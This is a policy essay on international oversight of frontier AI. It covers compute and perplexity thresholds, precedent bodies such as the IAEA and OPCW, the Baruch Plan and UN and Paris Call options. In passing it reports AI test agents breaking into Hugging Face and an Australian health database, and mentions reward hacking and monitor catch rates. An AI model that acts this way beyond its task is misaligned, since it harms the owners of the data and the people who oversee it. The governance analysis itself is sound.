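This is already a practical problem. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in early December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in a training run, and many had used far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), some of these had advanced the frontier. An international body that convened states when a training run reached 10^26 operations would not have met about most of the Claude models released that year.

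Training after the first stage weakens the compute threshold in a different way. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. In post-training, developers improve the model, often by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that a computing operation spent on one kind of training may add much more ability than an operation spent on another. A total that counts all operations equally can therefore be misleading. Leaving out post-training is worse, since a developer could stop pretraining just below the threshold and do the rest of the training in post-training.

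Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that new methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. They suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, with the help of broad capability tests. If a new model matched the previous best with a third of the computing, the panel would lower the threshold. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's thresholds without a new vote on the whole law. But each time the panel lowered the threshold, inspectors would have more places to visit, because far more organisations can afford 1,200 chips than 32,000.

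### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, rather than the computing behind it.

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which falls as models improve.

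OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better.

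Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

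Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure. If a better method produces a stronger pretrained model from the same number of chips, the loss falls while the count of operations stays the same. A METR researcher, speaking personally, made roughly this point in reactions collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Developers can also follow loss during training, so they could stop a run before it crossed a limit.

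Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a later model, o3, scored 149 with roughly the same loss. OpenAI's own graph also supports Kaplan's objection, since, as Don't Worry About the Vase observes, it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of the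 progress between those two models.

Kaplan also worries that if an agreement capped pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. This is plausible, given the link between reinforcement learning and reward hacking. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit moved.

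Finally, a developer could manipulate the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot compare or check the scores.

Even honest scores can mislead, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250. The average loss per token is 0.90 for the first model and 0.72 for the second, so the second looks much closer to the limit. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than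 they are.

An international body could fix the measurement problems more easily than the companies could. It could calculate the score per character instead of per token, keep a set of texts secret from all developers, and run the test itself in a sealed area of a chip. These steps would not answer Kaplan's main objection, so the body would also have to test the finished model after reinforcement learning.

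Kaplan is right that perplexity alone would make a poor limit, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements, so they disagree less than the exchange suggests. The objections also matter less for what the Call for Control proposes. A misleading score could cost a company billions or let a dangerous model through if a government used perplexity to forbid training, whereas a false alarm would take up only a few days of officials' time if an international body used it just to convene states. The body could therefore set several rough thresholds, including ones for computing power, perplexity and test results, and call a meeting when a model crossed any of them.

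At least one trigger should concern control rather than capability, such as a sharp fall in the share of planted harmful actions that a developer's monitors catch. Such a fall would give governments good reason to meet, even if the developer's models were no more capable than before and no other trigger had been reached.

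## Which earlier international bodies could serve as models?

Governments already run international organisations that deal with climate science, aviation, nuclear material and chemical weapons, and most proposals for an AI agency draw on one of them. Their powers vary widely. The climate panel only reviews research, the aviation body audits governments, and the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies send inspectors to sites.

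### What the four bodies do

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses evidence. The UN's weather and environment bodies founded it in 1988 and the General Assembly endorsed it, so it has no treaty of its own. It has about a dozen permanent staff and usually spends less than 10 million Swiss francs a year, because the scientists who write its reports are unpaid. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Governments approve each summary line by line, which is slow but makes the result hard for them to disown.

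An IPCC finding has consequences only if a government acts on it. After the panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the British government asked its climate advisers for a new target, and in 2019 Parliament made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty. But worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990, when the panel published its first report.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits states. Its auditors examine a country's aviation regulator, not the airlines. ICAO began work in 1947 under a 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention, and has a regular budget of a little over 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

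Other governments can penalise countries that fall short of ICAO's standards. The United States can bar those countries' airlines, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet the standards, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). In 2015 ICAO found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

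ICAO did not prevent the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. ICAO's audits check whether a state has a working regulator. The United States had one, but it had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. An AI body that audited only national regulators could similarly fail to notice that a regulator relied too heavily on the company it was supposed to check.

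The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds. Its statute took effect in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. It has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. If inspectors find a breach, the agency's board of 35 governments can report the country to the Security Council.

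In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples in North Korea and found that the country had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency's board reported this to the Security Council in 1993, but the response failed to stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and testing a bomb in 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test.

The agency also missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the programme ran partly in other buildings at the same complex. Governments responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to sign it. Access is still a problem even at known sites. In June 2026, Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reported that the agency's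 head was still having to insist on visits to Iran's enrichment sites.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a treaty that took effect in 1997. It has about 500 staff and an annual budget of roughly €80 million. It inspects private chemical plants as well as military stores. By July 2023, it had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

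On paper, the OPCW has the strongest inspection right of the four. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice. The inspected state cannot refuse, though it can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the OPCW's council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has ever demanded one. A government that does so may have to reveal how it knows where to look, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect the other state to demand an inspection in return.

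The OPCW's worst failure was in Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons, including in a 2018 attack on Douma that killed 43 people. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia had already vetoed a Security Council extension of the joint UN–OPCW investigation into who was responsible for such attacks.

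### Can any of them stop an activity inside a state?

| | Oversight | Authority | Technical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Reviews published research | None | None |
| ICAO | Audits national regulators | Adopts standards, but a state can declare that it will not follow one | None |
| IAEA | Measures nuclear material and visits sites | Can declare a breach, withdraw its own help and refer a state to the Security Council | Almost none: its seals reveal tampering but do not prevent it |
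| OPCW | Inspects chemical plants and weapons stores | Can suspend a member's rights and refer a case to the UN | None: states destroy the weapons while inspectors watch |

All four bodies do some form of oversight, but none can order a factory, laboratory or airline to stop work. Even ICAO's effective penalties were decisions by governments about their own airports and airspace. The IAEA and OPCW can refer a case to the Security Council, but it is also made up of governments.

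Some international bodies have had the power to enforce their decisions directly, but in unusual circumstances. In 1991, the Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq with the power to destroy its weapons. They had this power because Iraq had lost the Gulf War and other countries were threatening to use force again. The European Commission can fine a company or block a merger without asking the company's home government, but EU members had spent decades building a common legal system first. Neither way of gaining such powers seems available to a global body overseeing frontier AI.

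These bodies can still be useful even though they depend on governments. An international finding gives governments a reason to act and makes inaction harder to excuse. It let Japan restrict Thai airlines without sending its own inspectors to Bangkok, and made it harder for Thailand to dismiss the decision as a trade dispute. Such findings work well when many governments can act separately, as in aviation, and badly when they need one another's permission, as in the Security Council.

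### The plan for international ownership

In 1946 the United States proposed a body that would have combined oversight, authority and technical control. An American committee, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, had designed an authority to own the world's uranium mines and run dangerous nuclear plants. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version to the UN on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946) called for the authority to own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives.

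Ownership by the authority would have made inspection much simpler. Because the authority alone could lawfully have run dangerous plants, any other such plant would have been a breach, and inspectors would not have had to work out what it was for. The same rule for AI would allow only an international centre to carry out training runs above a certain size. Inspectors would still have to find hidden runs, but they would not have to argue about whether a declared run was safe.

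Baruch added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the whole system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and controls set up afterwards. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, thought removing the veto violated the UN Charter. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and according to the US Department of Energy's history, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

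A fairer version of the Baruch Plan would probably have failed too. The veto clause and the order of disarmament made the plan easy to reject, and Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer thought Baruch's version was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's view, given forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his.

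The order of concessions would be just as contentious for AI. If the leading country proposed to freeze development at today's level and keep its best models until inspections were working, its rivals would see the proposal as a way to preserve its lead.

By the 1950s geologists had found far more uranium than anyone expected, so owning all the mines was no longer realistic. Governments settled for a weaker successor to that plan, the IAEA, which carried out inspections and provided assistance.

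### Proposals for an AI agency

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, described four possible institutions in 2023. The first would assess evidence, like the IPCC. The second would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, like ICAO or the IAEA. The third would spread access to advanced AI, and the fourth would carry out joint safety research. The UN has since created something close to the first, the Scientific Panel. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, now co-chairs it.

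The Call for Control most resembles the standard-setting body. Ho and colleagues worried that such a body would be too slow, since international standards take a long time to negotiate, and that states might have little reason to join.

Trager and colleagues offer an answer to the second worry. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, much as ICAO audits regulators rather than airlines. If a small country attracted AI developers by promising not to inspect them, the organisation would refuse to certify it. Members would then ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from that country, and could stop selling the country advanced chips. A member that kept trading with the country could lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual problem with international enforcement, because states would have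 to cooperate to avoid enforcing the rules.

The scheme looks promising against countries that want to become havens for careless developers. It would be much weaker against the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity. If the United States stayed out, members would mostly cut themselves off from frontier models and the chips needed to build their own. Software is also harder to stop at a border than aircraft parts, and an import ban would not directly affect research models that never leave the company.

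Peter Kirchschläger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, wants an International Data-Based Systems Agency within the UN, modelled on the IAEA. He says "data-based systems" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he doubts that the systems are intelligent. His agency would promote peaceful uses, monitor risks and approve products before they reached the market. Approving products goes well beyond the role of the IAEA, which does not license reactors. Governments would have to give the agency that power in a treaty and enforce its refusals in their own courts.

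*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more modest start. National regulators would come first, and an international agency would harmonise their standards, monitor and inspect, and share the benefits of AI. Governments might later let the agency's auditors run tests in their data centres. This order seems more realistic, because international inspectors need to report to someone who has legal power.

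### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

The United Nations advisory body on AI considered an AI agency in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, but decided not to recommend one for the time being. It concluded that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It instead proposed a small AI office within the UN's own staff.

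The advisers said three things might change their minds: the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. They also warned that if governments waited for a threat to appear, any response might come too late.

By that standard, governments should reconsider. The advisers' first condition required only the prospect of uncontrollable systems, which is much easier to see now than it was in 2024, even though the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were neither uncontrollable nor untraceable.

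Cost was never a very strong objection, since the IAEA's entire regular budget would buy only about half the chips for the 90-day training run of 10^26 operations described earlier. A lack of political will is a more serious obstacle, and it is not clear that the 2026 incidents have removed it.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them criticise the idea of an "IAEA for AI". According to the Saudi newspaper Al Watan, Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, doubted in July 2026 that global control of AI was possible, because the systems are complex and so many organisations develop them.

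The biggest weakness of the IAEA as a model is that AI, unlike plutonium, can be copied. IAEA inspectors work largely by checking quantities of nuclear material against records. If a plant receives 100 kilograms of plutonium and can show them only 92, eight kilograms are missing, roughly enough for a bomb. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a ten-gigabit connection can transfer it in under half an hour.

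Nuclear-style inspection is much better suited to checking who is training a frontier model than who has one. Inspectors can count the chips used in a large training run, but they have little left to count once the model's weights have spread. Even chips are an imperfect substitute for uranium, since they are not radioactive and are harder to detect. An agency would have to act before the weights were released or stolen, whereas the IAEA can still usefully look for plutonium years after someone made it.

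Early nuclear programmes belonged to governments, while companies develop most frontier AI. This difference matters less because international inspections of private companies have a precedent: the OPCW has carried out thousands at private chemical plants, under rules that protect trade secrets. AI companies have more valuable secrets, and Trager and colleagues warn that states may use an inspection body to obtain them, as some states reportedly did through the IAEA. This risk is a reason to restrict what inspectors can copy and take away, but not to rule out inspections.

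Governments also do not agree on how dangerous advanced AI is. After Hiroshima, nobody had to prove that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but experts still disagree about how likely a severe loss of control over AI is. An IPCC-style panel can narrow that disagreement. But the Baruch Plan failed even though everyone understood the danger of atomic bombs, so agreement about a danger is not enough. Hatz describes an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw a benefit in limiting the spread of weapons.

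One practical lesson that carries over to AI fairly well is that inspectors need to understand the technology as well as the people they inspect. The American planners of 1946 wanted their proposed atomic authority to do its own advanced research, because an agency that only enforced rules might not recognise a new danger. An AI body could not afford to match the leading companies, but it could employ people who had recently built frontier models and give them enough computing power to run their own tests.

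No government has ever requested an OPCW challenge inspection, which suggests that inspections may never happen if they require one government to accuse another. An AI body should therefore choose some sites at random and visit them without waiting for a complaint, so that being inspected does not imply an accusation.

The IAEA's original bargain, which offered countries help with nuclear energy in return for inspections, is also worth copying with one change. Summerscales notes that some countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance, including India and Pakistan, later built weapons. An AI agency could not take back model weights it had handed out, but it could instead let members use a model running on the agency's own computers. Members could use the model for medicine or farming without holding a copy, and the agency could cut off a member that refused inspections, without needing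 a Security Council vote.

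## Is the UN the right place to pursue human control?

Governments can pursue human control of AI without the UN. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November France persuaded several governments and companies to sign commitments that included shutdown mechanisms for models. The venue largely determines who has a say and who can block a decision.

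### What the UN offers

On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Most countries are as exposed as Australia. They don't build frontier models and can't inspect them, but an agent being tested in California can still get into their databases.

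The UN is the only place where nearly every country has a seat. Its advisory body on AI reported in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, and only seven took part in all of them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) treats this as a paradox, since governments have created many AI frameworks but few states participate continuously in the important ones.

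A seat can give a country influence over what others have to report, though it doesn't let the country stop an agent. Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council in September for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If only the countries with leading developers wrote that definition, they might leave out a break-in that exposed a small amount of data, even though the ministry that owned the data would probably want it included.

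The UN can also produce evidence that many governments will accept, because the members of its Scientific Panel come from every region. A ministry without its own testers has to rely on someone else's, and it may distrust an American institute's view of an American company or a Chinese institute's view of a Chinese one.

Finally, the General Assembly can start treaty negotiations over the objections of powerful states, and those objections need not prevent a treaty. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60 to open talks on a cybercrime convention, with the United States and the EU's members against. Those governments then joined the talks, presumably because they didn't want others to write the text without them. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. The process took five years, and the United States did not sign when the convention opened for signature in 2025.

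### What governments say they want

The US government opposes giving the UN any authority over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Scientific Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. On 22 September President Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

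Kratsios did describe cooperation he would accept, in which governments build their own expertise and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. Common test methods and voluntary incident reports might fit that description, but inspectors with a right of entry would not.

China speaks much more warmly of the UN. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Ma welcomed the Panel and the Global Dialogue as a significant step forward. In the Security Council in September 2026, Chinese ambassador Fu Cong asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). These statements commit China to little, because it does not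 promise in any of them to let outsiders into its laboratories.

China also has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which would probably be based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are cooperation on innovation, a smaller gap between rich and poor countries, and better coordination of rules, but not inspection. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see China's AI diplomacy as a threat to American interests. As long as the American government shares that suspicion, it may be less willing to join a UN body that China praises.

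Russia wants human control, but wants each state to decide what it involves. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that states should set these controls at the national level, and that any dialogue must be intergovernmental and rest on consensus, according to Xinhua. Russia took the same position on autonomous weapons.

European governments want both international rules and their own AI industry. The president of the European Commission signed the Call for Control. In the Security Council, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN framework. President Macron told the Assembly that countries must be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", but he also said that France intends to take part in the race to build them.

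India puts more weight on access. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance must address risks, but also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South. Many developing countries have the same priority. In May 2026, an intergovernmental group that China had helped found met at the UN to discuss AI capacity-building. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, linked AI to the UN's development goals at the meeting (Fu 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). A government whose hospitals have few computers may reasonably care more about getting AI than about tests in San Francisco of whether AI systems can be shut down.

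### Can the UN do anything if the United States refuses?

The most serious objection to the UN is that the United States, which has most of the leading developers, can refuse to take part and can veto any binding Security Council decision. Even a joint statement is hard to arrange there. When Slovenia initiated one on AI and peace in December 2025, only three of the other fourteen members supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

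Moving the talks elsewhere would not remove this obstacle. The American government did not sign the French declaration either. Any arrangement that needs inspectors inside American laboratories must be backed by American law, or at least tolerated by the American government.

Much of what the UN could do doesn't require all the major powers to agree. The Panel publishes even though the United States voted against its membership. The General Assembly could define AI incidents or adopt model standards by majority vote, and any country could then write them into its own law. The veto matters mainly for sanctions and other binding measures, which the Call for Control did not request.

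American companies have also been more open to international rules than their government has. Sam Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Dario Amodei asked for systems that would let states evaluate models and verify compliance. The companies could voluntarily give a UN body test results or access. But they could withdraw that access whenever it became inconvenient, and the US government might pressure them to do so.

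The objection therefore rules out a UN inspectorate for frontier developers, at least for now, and any UN limit on training that would bind American companies. It is much weaker against a UN role in evidence, definitions and standards. American policy could also change. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position. Trump's term ends in January 2029, when treaty talks begun in 2027 would probably still be going on.

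### How slow is the UN?

Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The table shows how many models one company would release during various UN processes at that pace.

| UN process | Time | Models at Google's pace |
|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in to the Panel's brief on it | 2 months | 5 |
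| From the first Global Dialogue session to the second | 10 months | 25 |
| Guterres's deadline for a risk framework | 1 year | 30 |
| From the Global Digital Compact to the Panel's first report | 21 months | 53 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UN. Google is unlikely to keep up that pace for years, and many new models are cheaper or slightly better versions of older ones. The UN also doesn't have to respond to each release. A rule on how quickly developers must be able to stop a model would still apply to the thirtieth model. Test questions and capability thresholds go out of date much faster, so a body that meets once a year shouldn't write them.

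The UN can also move quickly when it only has to study or discuss something. Two days after the Panel's brief, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. The Panel has to report every year, whereas the climate panel's assessments take six or seven years, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns that the climate panel's longer cycle allows more review, and that the AI Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

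The UN slows down when governments have to make commitments, as in the weapons talks. But legislation outside the UN is slow too. The EU, for example, has postponed its rules on human oversight.

### Staff and competing aims

The UN has few technical staff of its own to work on frontier models, and they are spread across many agencies. Oweke describes agencies competing for shrinking donations, lobbying governments to extend their own mandates, and giving self-serving advice about procedure. When governments set up the Panel, they turned to a working group of several agencies to support it because they did not want to leave that job to the UN's technology office alone.

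Governments could fix the staff shortage more easily than the rivalry. The IAEA borrows specialists whose home governments keep paying them, and national AI safety institutes could lend testers to the UN in the same way. But a country that lends experts may gain influence over the findings, so a UN team would need people from several institutes.

The UN's aims are also divided between helping countries get AI and keeping AI under control, and the Panel has to cover opportunities and impacts along with risks. Control could easily get less attention than subjects that more governments care about. But the wider agenda gives poorer countries a reason to take part. A government that gets computing power, training or help with testing has something to lose if it ignores the safety rules that come with them.

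### How independent is the Scientific Panel?

A shared evidence base is useful only if governments trust it. Four days after the Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article, published in the British newspaper Byline Times on 25 September 2026, also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after its investigation.

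The ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, and the Panel's brief criticised both OpenAI's security and the way developers train agents. It is hard to say which way such ties would bias a member. Both companies had early backers who also pay for research on the dangers of AI, so a member with links to those backers might exaggerate the risk rather than play it down. But the ties give any government that dislikes the Panel's next report an excuse to dismiss it.

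Oweke had pointed out a more direct problem in June, that four of the Panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. Developing countries had wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on protecting the Panel from the technology industry, but the industry funds much of the research, so few experts on frontier models have never taken its money.

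The resolution that created the Panel did not settle how the Panel would write its rules of procedure. At the climate panel, all member governments meet to decide such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. That panel adopted its policy only in 2011, 23 years after its founding, following an outside review of its work. The AI panel could adopt one much sooner. It could publish every member's employers, grants and investments, and keep members from drafting or approving passages about a company they have ties to. This would be better than excluding everyone with such ties, which would rule out many of the people who understand the technology.

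The way a report is framed can also bias it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the definition of AI in the Panel's July report leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. This is a weakness in a document meant to support human control, because governments can't decide who should be able to stop a system if the report doesn't identify who runs it.

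### The Paris Call

Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the launch of the Call for Control. Counts of the Paris Call's signatories differ. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) gives the Canadian government's initial list of six countries and ten companies, but the declaration was open to more. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine countries, and lists nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

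The text is more specific about technical control than the Call for Control is. Developers promise fail-safe ways to stop any model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. The agents broke into Hugging Face at these stages, which most laws on model releases don't cover. The words "within their control" exclude copies of published models that run elsewhere. The signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from such models, but don't say how to prevent it.

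Other promises could help countries without their own testers. Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when it crosses borders. Australia would have an interest in such laws.

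The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which lets a company keep doing what it does now. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and that it contains no shared risk limits. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

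Even so, the Paris Call has one clear advantage over a UN resolution. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it themselves, and they operate the systems that might need to be shut down. If an outsider later finds that one of them cannot shut down a training run, the company will have broken its own promise.

### What the other routes could do

| Route | What it could do about control that the UN could not | What the UN could do that it could not |
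|---|---|---|
| Coalition of willing states | Agree to sell access to their markets only to developers that pass shutdown tests, without waiting for objectors | Give every country a say in the standard |
| US–China agreement | Limit training in the two countries that have about nine tenths of AI computing capacity | Represent the countries that neither power consults |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Run technical tests on new models within weeks | Turn the findings into commitments by governments |
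| Paris Call | Get direct promises from the developers that hold the switches | Open treaty talks with nearly universal membership |
| Agreement among companies | Install shutdown systems and share warnings at once | Speak for people outside the companies |

An agreement between the United States and China could affect the course of AI development more than anything else in the table, but the two countries are far from reaching one. After a three-day summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The leaders announced no limits on development.

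An incident channel would still be useful. Suppose an American company's test agents break into a Chinese hospital network. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the American government. A call from Washington within the hour could explain what had happened and how to remove the agents. But this depends on relations staying good enough for each side to believe the other, and at the same summit the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

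The safety institutes have the technical skill that the UN lacks. Their network began in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members included the United States but not China, so Chinese developers have little reason to accept the network's methods as neutral. The institutes also have no shared authority. If the British institute finds that a model ignores stop orders, it can inform the others, but the network can't block the model's release.

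Companies could act fastest, since they don't need a new law to test their own off switches. Sixteen of them, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, made joint promises in 2024 when they signed the Frontier Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. An agreement to delay new models would be harder, because competitors who jointly hold back a product may break competition law. Governments would probably have to permit such an agreement, and should then decide its terms, because companies could otherwise use safety as an excuse to limit competition.

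The G20 lies somewhere between these routes and the UN. Its members include the United States, China, India and the EU, and it is much smaller than the General Assembly. Britain holds its presidency in 2027, and Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement there. The G20 has no permanent staff to carry out such an agreement, and most African countries are represented only through the African Union.

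### A division of labour

These routes can be pursued together. The Center on International Cooperation describes coalitions, the US–China deal and the UN's processes as three scales at which AI governance is now developing, and suggests that the coalitions and the deal might eventually be brought into the UN's processes. The UN could leave testing and shutdown to those able to do them, and concentrate on work that needs nearly every country.

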